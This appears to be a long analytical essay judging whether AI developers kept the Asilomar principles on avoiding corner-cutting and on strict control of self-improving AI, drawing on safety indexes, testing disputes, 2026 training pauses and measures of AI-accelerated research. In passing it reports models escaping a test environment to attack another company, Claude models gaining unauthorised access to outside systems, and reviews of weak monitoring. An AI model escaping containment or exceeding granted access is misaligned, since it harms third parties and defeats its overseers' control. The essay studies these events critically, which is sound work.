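The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, now grades AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators across six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the latest edition, which came out in July 2026. The experts give letter grades instead of counting passes.

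None of the companies did well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports overall grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. The highest grade there was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

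The index isn't a test of compliance with the Asilomar principles and isn't presented as one. The organisation behind it campaigns for tighter control of AI, although outside experts award the grades.

Letter grades let the experts weigh good and bad conduct together. The experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", as Krishan reports, and still ranked it first. But it's hard to tell from a grade how much any single fact counted. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary also gives only one letter for each company in each area, so it doesn't show how much the seven experts disagreed.

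Small disagreements between graders could change a company's overall grade. Anthropic's overall score was 2.66, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and a B− starts at 2.7. If the overall score is a simple average of 42 grades, one from each of seven experts in each of six areas, then raising a single grade from a C to an A− would have been about enough to give Anthropic a B−. The gap between Anthropic and the companies that failed is much less sensitive to such disagreements.

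The experts also have answers to a survey that the Future of Life Institute sends to companies, a source the White House study lacked. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the previous edition. The survey can reveal facts that a company has never published, but the answers are still the company's own account of itself.

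### Wording, disclosure and conduct

OpenAI passed 83% of the indicators in the White House study, scored 33% in SaferAI's and got a C from the panel. These results are compatible because the graders were measuring different things:

| Scorers | What they examined | What they mainly measured | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks | Wording: how much a company promised, and how clearly | 33% |
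| Wang and colleagues | Companies' public documents | Disclosure: what a company said it had done | 83% |
| Future of Life Institute's panel | Public evidence and survey answers | A mixture of wording, disclosure and conduct | C |
| G7 Research Group | Governments' actions between summits | Conduct, as far as outsiders can see it | Not applicable |

A company's scores for conduct, disclosure and wording can differ. A company with excellent security will do badly on disclosure if it keeps its measures secret, and one that publishes a strict framework will do well on wording even if it then ignores the framework. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study because Meta's framework was more explicit about some risks, but Google did better than Meta in the White House study, as did Google DeepMind in the Future of Life Institute's index.

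A company can break a promise to avoid corner-cutting or to apply strict safety measures only through its conduct. Its wording and disclosures are evidence of that conduct, but not a reliable substitute for it. No score from these studies, low or high, therefore proves that a signatory broke or kept the Asilomar principles.

An indicator could still help to identify a clear violation if it used the most lenient admissible reading of the principle and if a fail required evidence of what the company did, not just its silence. For "avoid corner-cutting", an indicator might be whether the company skipped a safety test that it had called necessary before release. Even the company would find it hard to defend a reading that allowed this, unless it had a good reason to change its mind about the test.

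Outsiders can seldom answer such a question from published documents, but an auditor with access to the company's records could. Few companies promise to give an auditor that access. G42 committed to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, but Stelling and colleagues note that it covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required safety report before a release without judging whether the safeguards in it were strict enough.

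## Judging "avoid corner-cutting" on the record

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both signed the Asilomar principles and have since run Google DeepMind and xAI, which build some of the most capable AI models. Whether either company broke the race avoidance principle depends on what counts as cutting a corner. At least three readings are defensible, and the same release can break the principle under one reading but not under another.

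### Three ways to cut a corner

On the *own-policy* reading, a company cuts a corner when it skips a safety step it has publicly promised to take. Outsiders can check this fairly easily because the company has published the standard. But this reading rewards companies for promising little, since a company with no safety policy could release an untested model and still pass.

On the *peer* reading, a company cuts a corner when it takes less care than other leading developers. This standard applies even to a company that promised nothing, but it works badly when companies are racing each other. Suppose four laboratories each test their models for 90 days, then all cut this to ten for fear of falling behind. None takes less care than the others, so none has cut a corner on this reading, even though the principle is meant to prevent exactly this. Some companies' own policies include comparisons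 with competitors, which gives the own-policy reading the same weakness.

On the *risk* reading, a company cuts a corner when it takes less care than the danger of its system requires. This reading best matches the purpose of safety standards, but people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about how much care is enough.

Conduct is clearly corner-cutting only if it fails under all three readings. For example, a company that promises 90 days of testing and does 60, while its rivals do 30, has broken its promise but still tested for longer than they did.

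### Shorter tests at OpenAI

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests of new models from months to days. Its sources were eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. The word "reckless" came from a current tester, and former employees accused the company of cutting corners.

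OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company had a "good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". He had a point, since an automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week. But according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the tests had also become less thorough, with fewer resources behind them.

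The closest case to a broken promise involved *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on specialised material. Testers do this to see what a determined criminal could get from the model. In its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI said it would test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. The Decoder found that the safety report for the newer o3-mini gave results from such a test only for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. It may have run the tests without publishing them, so this is only a possible failure on the own-policy reading. OpenAI replaced the framework with a new version within days of the Financial Times report.

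No confirmed signatory was running OpenAI at the time. Musk had left its board in 2018, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, whom the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists as a signatory, left the company in May 2024. Unless Sam Altman also signed, the shorter tests are evidence about the race that the principle was supposed to prevent, not about whether a signatory kept the principle.

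### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most direct case against a company led by a signatory concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public on March 25, 2025, and said it beat competitors on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card with the release. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June, with Hassabis running Google DeepMind throughout.

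Google had made at least two relevant promises. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on major new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to be publicly transparent about its safety tests, including "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part.

On August 29, 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise. They complained that the card had no real detail about outside tests, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had examined the model. The list of signatories has since grown to 63 and includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

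Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes a spokesperson who said the model had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including by the institute. But Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release, so the institute's findings can't have influenced the decision to release it.

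Much of the dispute was about the word "deployment". Google had labelled the first public version "experimental". In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the parliamentarians answered that a model has been deployed "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. They were right about the word's ordinary meaning. Google's better defence is that the Seoul wording they relied on sets no deadline for a company to explain its tests. On a lenient version of the own-policy reading, Google was late but kept its promise. That excuse isn't absurd, but it is poor, because people had been using the model for three months before the full report came out.

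The peer reading doesn't settle the matter either, because Google did worse than the best of its competitors and about as well as the worst. OpenAI and Anthropic usually published a safety report with a major model. But Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish any safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model".

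On the risk reading, a late document is weak evidence of poor testing, because Google may have tested the model thoroughly and been slow to write it up.

### xAI and Grok 4

Musk's company, xAI, has a worse record on disclosure. It had signed the same Seoul commitments as Google. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but the final version didn't appear until August. The promise had a specific deadline, so it's easy to verify that xAI missed it.

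In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which it promoted as the most intelligent model in the world, without a model card. It published one about six weeks later. Safety researchers at two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly criticised the release. The facts were not in doubt, and the researchers' own employers normally did better.

xAI's handling of Grok 4 probably fails the own-policy reading, though xAI has the same excuse as Google, that no deadline was set. It also fails the peer reading more clearly than Google did. Google published a card after three weeks, and Meta published one with Llama 4. OpenAI could at least argue that GPT-4.1 wasn't its most advanced model, but xAI couldn't argue that about Grok 4.

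The risk reading is again the hard one to judge. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said after the release that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI ran the tests but skipped the report. When the public started using the model, outsiders could not judge whether those tests were good enough.

### Resignations in 2026

People who leave a company can say things that its reports leave out. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs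 to.

Robinson's opinion deserves some weight because of his job. A broken culture is a reason to expect skipped steps, but to show that someone cut a corner, we would still need to know which step they skipped. Both men were also judging companies whose leaders are not confirmed signatories.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

The best evidence that developers have avoided cutting corners is that they have recently given up time for safety, since time is what a company racing its competitors can least spare.

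OpenAI announced such a step in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and much of the work on its upcoming model Astra was on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring also used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

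However, OpenAI took these steps after its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. In the same announcement, it admitted that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was careful in August, but also evidence that it wasn't careful enough before then.

Anthropic had similar problems that summer and paused some training for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

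Anthropic's next delay was different because no incident prompted it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off *pretraining* (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

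*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic didn't stop the rest of its research, so the model it starts training in January can benefit from whatever its staff discover in the meantime.

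Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Amodei compared the delay with the gap between competitors, which is what matters on the peer reading. Lifland compared it with the arrival of the danger, which is closer to the risk reading. His estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to allow more work on security. Six more weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

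Some critics think any company still in the race is taking too little care. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. He changed the 50 to 85 after reading about another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving future models. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he repeats that the driver needs to stop. Lifland also wants a halt, but thinks the 14-day wait would do more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept it up. His group estimates that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

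A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) questioned whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's training schedule could check, and Amodei says the company has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

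### The facts against the readings

The table sets five of these facts against the three readings. "Fails" means that the conduct counts as cutting a corner.

| Conduct | Confirmed signatory in charge | Own policy | Peers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cuts testing from months to days (reported April 2025) | None | Possibly fails | Unknown | Disputed |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (March 2025) | Hassabis | Fails, unless a late report is enough | Fails against the best, not the worst | Not shown |
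| xAI releases Grok 4 without a model card (July 2025) | Musk | Fails, unless a late report is enough | Fails | Not shown |
| OpenAI leaves some tool-using runs unmonitored (before August 2026) | None | Not shown | Unknown | Fails |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks (November 2026) | None | Passes | Passes | Disputed |

On the public evidence, none of the five cases violates the principle under every reading. Grok 4 comes closest. xAI's head had signed the principle, and if the company's records showed that it had released the model without serious tests for dangerous capabilities, that would probably be a clear case of cutting corners.

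OpenAI's monitoring gap clearly fails the risk reading, because its models escaped and attacked another company. But California's allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies is still before a court, and nobody has shown that its competitors monitored more. The table omits the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the company's policy required.

For both Google and xAI, outsiders could see that a report was missing, but only people inside the company knew what tests it had run.

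### "Actively cooperate"

The race avoidance principle says that teams should "actively cooperate" to avoid cutting corners, which is not literally a ban on cutting them. A laboratory with excellent safety practices would therefore break the principle if it refused to work with anyone else. One that cooperated sincerely and still cut corners could claim to have kept the letter of the principle, though I doubt many signatories would accept that claim.

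AI companies have cooperated to some extent. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members have since agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Google's membership is enough for Hassabis to meet a lenient reading of "actively cooperate". xAI was not a member when it released Grok 4, but it had signed the Seoul commitments alongside its competitors. That is only limited cooperation, but it makes a clear violation hard to establish.

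Musk himself explained the difficulty in 2017, saying in Conn's article on the principle that companies "kind of have to race" and that if your competitor is racing and you don't, "they will crush you". This pressure gives a company a motive to cut corners even if it would rather not, and a reason to want an agreement that binds its competitors too.

Nine years later, many people inside the companies thought such an agreement was still out of reach. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. If they are right, it would be fairer to ask what each company has done to help build those tools than to blame any one of them for failing to arrange a joint slowdown.

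So far the leaders have mostly expressed support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' statement. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for slower progress in September. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

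The companies also acted separately in the 2026 pauses, each stopping for its own reasons and for as long as it chose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic's strategy relies more on competition than on cooperation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This might prevent a good deal of corner-cutting, but a company could do all of it without cooperating with anyone.

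### No standard to cut corners on

"Corner" is vague, but this seldom causes trouble in trades with written standards. If an electrician leaves out an earth connection that the wiring code requires, everyone will agree that they cut a corner. In AI, people mostly disagree about what a complete job would have included. Even if the Financial Times report is right in every detail, we can't say how far OpenAI's tests fell short, because no shared standard specified how long they should take or what they should cover. The Decoder notes that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning tests either.

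A shared standard would do more to make the principle judgeable than an exact definition of "corner-cutting" would. If the term meant leaving out any step that a safety standard requires, the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be unresolved, because no shared standard gives a date for the report. But suppose the term stayed vague and the companies had all accepted a standard that said, "Publish the model card on the day the public can first use the model." Google would have missed that deadline by three weeks and xAI by six, and calling a model "experimental" would not have helped. The parliamentarians asked Google for something very similar, a definition of deployment and a timetable for its reports.

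A shared standard would also make the different readings of "avoid corner-cutting" agree more often. If every company adopted it, a company that skipped a step would break its own policy and do less than any peer that complied. People could still say the standard was too weak for the risk, but they would be arguing about one document rather than each release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a partial standard of this kind. It requires signatories to assess and report on certain severe risks, but lets each one decide how much risk is acceptable.

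In 2017 the drafters had no common standard to point to. The computer scientist Susan Craw told Conn that the principle would be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". But people can only hold themselves to a standard if they know what it is, and nobody had yet written the standards on which the signatories had agreed not to cut corners.

### The charge of March 2023

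The Future of Life Institute nonetheless declared that the laboratories were not showing the "commensurate care" that Principle 20 prescribes. It quoted the principle in its open letter calling for a pause, published on March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It is unclear how the Institute could judge the whole field when a single release is so hard to judge.

Principle 20 doesn't say who must do the planning, so the Institute could accuse "AI labs" in general without showing what any one of them had done, and no laboratory could clear itself by publishing its test records. The letter's complaint about an "out-of-control race" seems to fit Principle 5 much better, but to make a charge under that principle, the Institute would have had to name a team that cut a corner or refused to cooperate, and identify the standard it fell short of. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the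 Institute instead asks the laboratories to develop "shared safety protocols" under outside audit, which is roughly what Principle 5 had always lacked.

The Institute also wrote that not even the creators of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. That claim didn't depend on inside information, because developers openly admitted that they didn't understand how their models worked. If AI might bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth, as Principle 20 says, then building it without understanding it falls short of commensurate care on most readings, even if nobody defines exactly how much care that is.

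The weak point is whether GPT-4 was that kind of AI. A defender could say that it was a useful chatbot with limited dangers, and that OpenAI's six months of testing were plenty. Two years later, critics of OpenAI's shorter tests cited those six months as the better practice. Altman responded that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5. The Institute gave references for the risks of AI, but none for its claim that the planning wasn't happening.

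The demand for a pause was much easier to check than the charge. The pause was to last six months and cover systems more powerful than GPT-4, a rough threshold. The Institute wanted it to be "public and verifiable". Musk signed the letter and announced xAI less than four months later. By late September 2023, anyone could see that the laboratories had not paused.

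## Judging "strict safety and control measures" on the record

A company accused of breaking the self-improvement principle has two possible defences. It can deny that the principle covers its AI, or it can accept that it does and argue that its safety and control measures are strict.

Either the denial or the claim of strictness would be enough, but evidence for one does little to support the other. The company needs to show what its AI does and how fast it is improving to support the denial, or who monitors the AI, what it can access and who can stop it to support the claim of strictness.

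### "Designed to recursively self-improve"

Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, and some of that code is used to build the next Claude. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Whether this makes Claude a system "designed to recursively self-improve" depends on how we read "self", "recursively" and "designed".

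Anthropic's weakest excuse would be that Claude isn't improving "itself" because it helps build a different model that replaces it, rather than rewriting itself as it works. If successors didn't count, the principle would miss the main way AI developers expect AI to improve itself.

"Recursively" is more open to argument. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also equates it with fully automated AI research. A broader reading includes loops that involve people, in which the model speeds up the staff, the staff build a better model, and the better model speeds them up more.

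"Designed" refers to purpose, and a general coding assistant could speed up AI research without being built to do so. But this defense is getting weaker, because a company racing to automate AI research can't easily claim that its models' research ability is accidental. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research.

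AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, fits the wording more literally. It is an agent that uses Google's Gemini models to search for better algorithms. It found a way to make one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, so it helped improve the model it runs on. But this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which few people would call rapid improvement.

The principle also covers systems designed to "self-replicate". Anthropic says its agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents, so the number of copies at work can grow without a person starting each one. But the copies still depend on computers the company controls, and a program that spreads on its own would fit the phrase much better.

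### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of how much of the work they led, and those ratings could be wrong.

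If the principle covers only full autonomy, 26% is a good defence, because people led the other 74%. But it may not last long. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

The 26% also leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead. If Claude did 26% of the work and didn't help with the rest, the staff would get through only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much as before. Other estimates are much higher. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, concluded from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with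 him.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a larger figure by starting from the results. She estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before to explain Anthropic's recent progress. In her simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

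With the same computing power, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten. She calls this figure very uncertain, and a small change in the model would move it a lot. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a factor of about twelve. Even Kwa's lower figure suggests that Claude does much more for Anthropic's research than the 26% implies.

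### How fast is "rapidly"?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

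METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. When researchers become more productive, their company has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the extra speed comes from the added computing power. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by four and the company multiplies compute by four to match, progress is four times as fast, but the labour alone would have made it only about 2.1 times as fast. This objection lowers the estimate of AI's direct contribution, but it is weaker evidence that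 the loop is harmless, since on his account AI's usefulness is also the reason for buying the computers.

Whether a doubling in the pace of progress counts as "rapid" depends on which company's framework we use. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, a doubling caused by AI is enough to cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its "Critical" level for self-improvement much higher, at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind has deleted a numerical threshold from its framework and refers to progress that accelerates "substantially", which arguably includes a doubling.

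The principle's wording is "could lead to", so it applies before the rapid growth arrives. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is enough to satisfy "could", even if "rapidly" means something more dramatic than a doubling, as some participants at Asilomar in 2017 probably intended.

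### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic took three positions on its own threshold in about three months. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it "plausible" that it had exceeded that factor. METR used one of the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97.

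The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, so "not yet" wrongly suggested a clear distance from the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings and thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this statement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

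Its policy allows this, because either observed or expected acceleration is enough. The statement also settles part of the argument about Principle 22, because a company that expects AI to double the pace of AI progress can't deny that its AI *could* lead to rapid improvement. Anthropic can still argue that Claude isn't "designed" to improve itself, or that a process led mostly by people isn't "recursive".

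The other companies have published less. In February, OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach even the lower "High" level for self-improvement, a level roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the critical levels in its framework. Both companies have released stronger models since, so these statements are weak evidence about December 2026. xAI does not appear to have published any comparable figure.

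Such denials are also becoming harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were getting better at AI research and that this ability was getting harder to measure.

### Strict compared with what?

If a company accepts that the principle covers its AI, it has to defend its safeguards. Anthropic has let outsiders examine its safety case more closely than most companies have. In August it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

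Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

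This is much better evidence that the models weren't yet very dangerous than that the measures were strict. Even weak measures can be enough for a model that isn't very dangerous. As the models become more capable, Anthropic will have to rely more on the safeguards, which the reviewers trusted less.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. An unconvincing report also doesn't prove that the safeguards behind it are lax. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar criticism of Anthropic's previous report on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. In one place, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

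Judging these measures is hard partly because there is no accepted test of whether they work. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Even an engineer with full access to a laboratory could list every safeguard and still not know whether they would work.

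"Strict" can also mean either demanding or enforced without exception, and the two are easy to confuse. A company can have demanding rules but apply them unevenly, or have modest rules and apply them every time.

Anthropic's record is worse on exceptions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several lapses that the company disclosed in August. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run.

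Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

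The wider search was thorough, and Anthropic chose to publish the results. But a control whose failure goes unnoticed for seven months is not strict in the teacher's sense. An outside partner built the tests, which explains the mistake but not why nobody at Anthropic noticed the result for so long.

### Fourteen days

The 14-day wait, which Amodei announced on November 30 as an experiment, directly interrupts the self-improvement loop. For two weeks, Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of research on making models more capable. Most safeguards instead limit what a model can do while it works.

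The rule is also unusually easy to check. Someone with access to Anthropic's records could compare the date a model was ready with the date researchers began using it for capabilities work. People would disagree somewhat about what counts as "ready" and which research is for capabilities, but using the model on the third day to speed up the next model's training would break the rule on any sensible reading.

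At twice the old pace, Anthropic gives up at most the progress that used to take about four weeks by waiting 14 days, and probably less, because its staff can keep working with the previous model. The trial is less strict than Amodei's own proposal for legislation, which suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long, before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He could fairly answer that a law would also bind competitors, while Anthropic is now waiting alone.

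The length also matters less than what happens during the wait. Even a short wait could prevent serious harm if staff use the two weeks to test the model and someone has the authority to extend the wait when a test goes badly. Without testing, the wait would only delay that harm. Since the wait is an experiment, Anthropic can end it without breaking a promise.

### Verdicts

The table gives a verdict for four readings of Principle 22. In the last three, the principle covers any AI that greatly speeds up its developer's research, and these readings differ only in what "strict" means.

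| Reading | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only AI that builds its successor without people leading the work | Not violated | Not violated | Not violated | Not violated |
| "Strict" means stricter than at an ordinary software company | Not violated | Not violated | Not violated | Cannot be told |
| "Strict" means without exceptions | Violated | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
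| "Strict" means enough to contain a model that tries to escape control | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
| Is the company's head a confirmed signatory? | No | No | Yes: Hassabis | Yes: Musk |

The first row reads the principle as applying only once AI has fully automated a company's research, and there is no public sign that any company has reached that point. That reading is defensible, so no company has clearly violated the principle. But it isn't the best reading, because the drafters wanted controls on systems that "could" grow rapidly, and a company that waits until AI runs all its research before applying strict measures will have waited too long. The reading will also become harder to defend each year if the share of work that people lead keeps falling, since a laboratory where AI led 95% of the research could still say that it hadn't reached full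 autonomy.

Anthropic gets "violated" because of lapses it disclosed itself. A defender could say some of them may have happened before Claude was speeding up research enough for the principle to apply. OpenAI would get the same verdict for the gaps in its monitoring before August if its models were speeding up its research as much as Claude speeds up Anthropic's, but it hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether they were. It might fail the fourth reading too, since its models escaped from a test environment. A company that disclosed nothing would get "cannot be told" in most rows, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking.

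Neither Amodei nor Altman is a confirmed signatory. If Amodei didn't sign, "violated" means that Anthropic fell short of a standard that thousands of other people endorsed. That is a reasonable criticism, because the signatories meant the standard to apply to any such system, whoever builds it, but it would be wrong to accuse Amodei of breaking his word. If he did sign, the verdict on Anthropic's safeguards would be the same, but he could also be accused of breaking his word.

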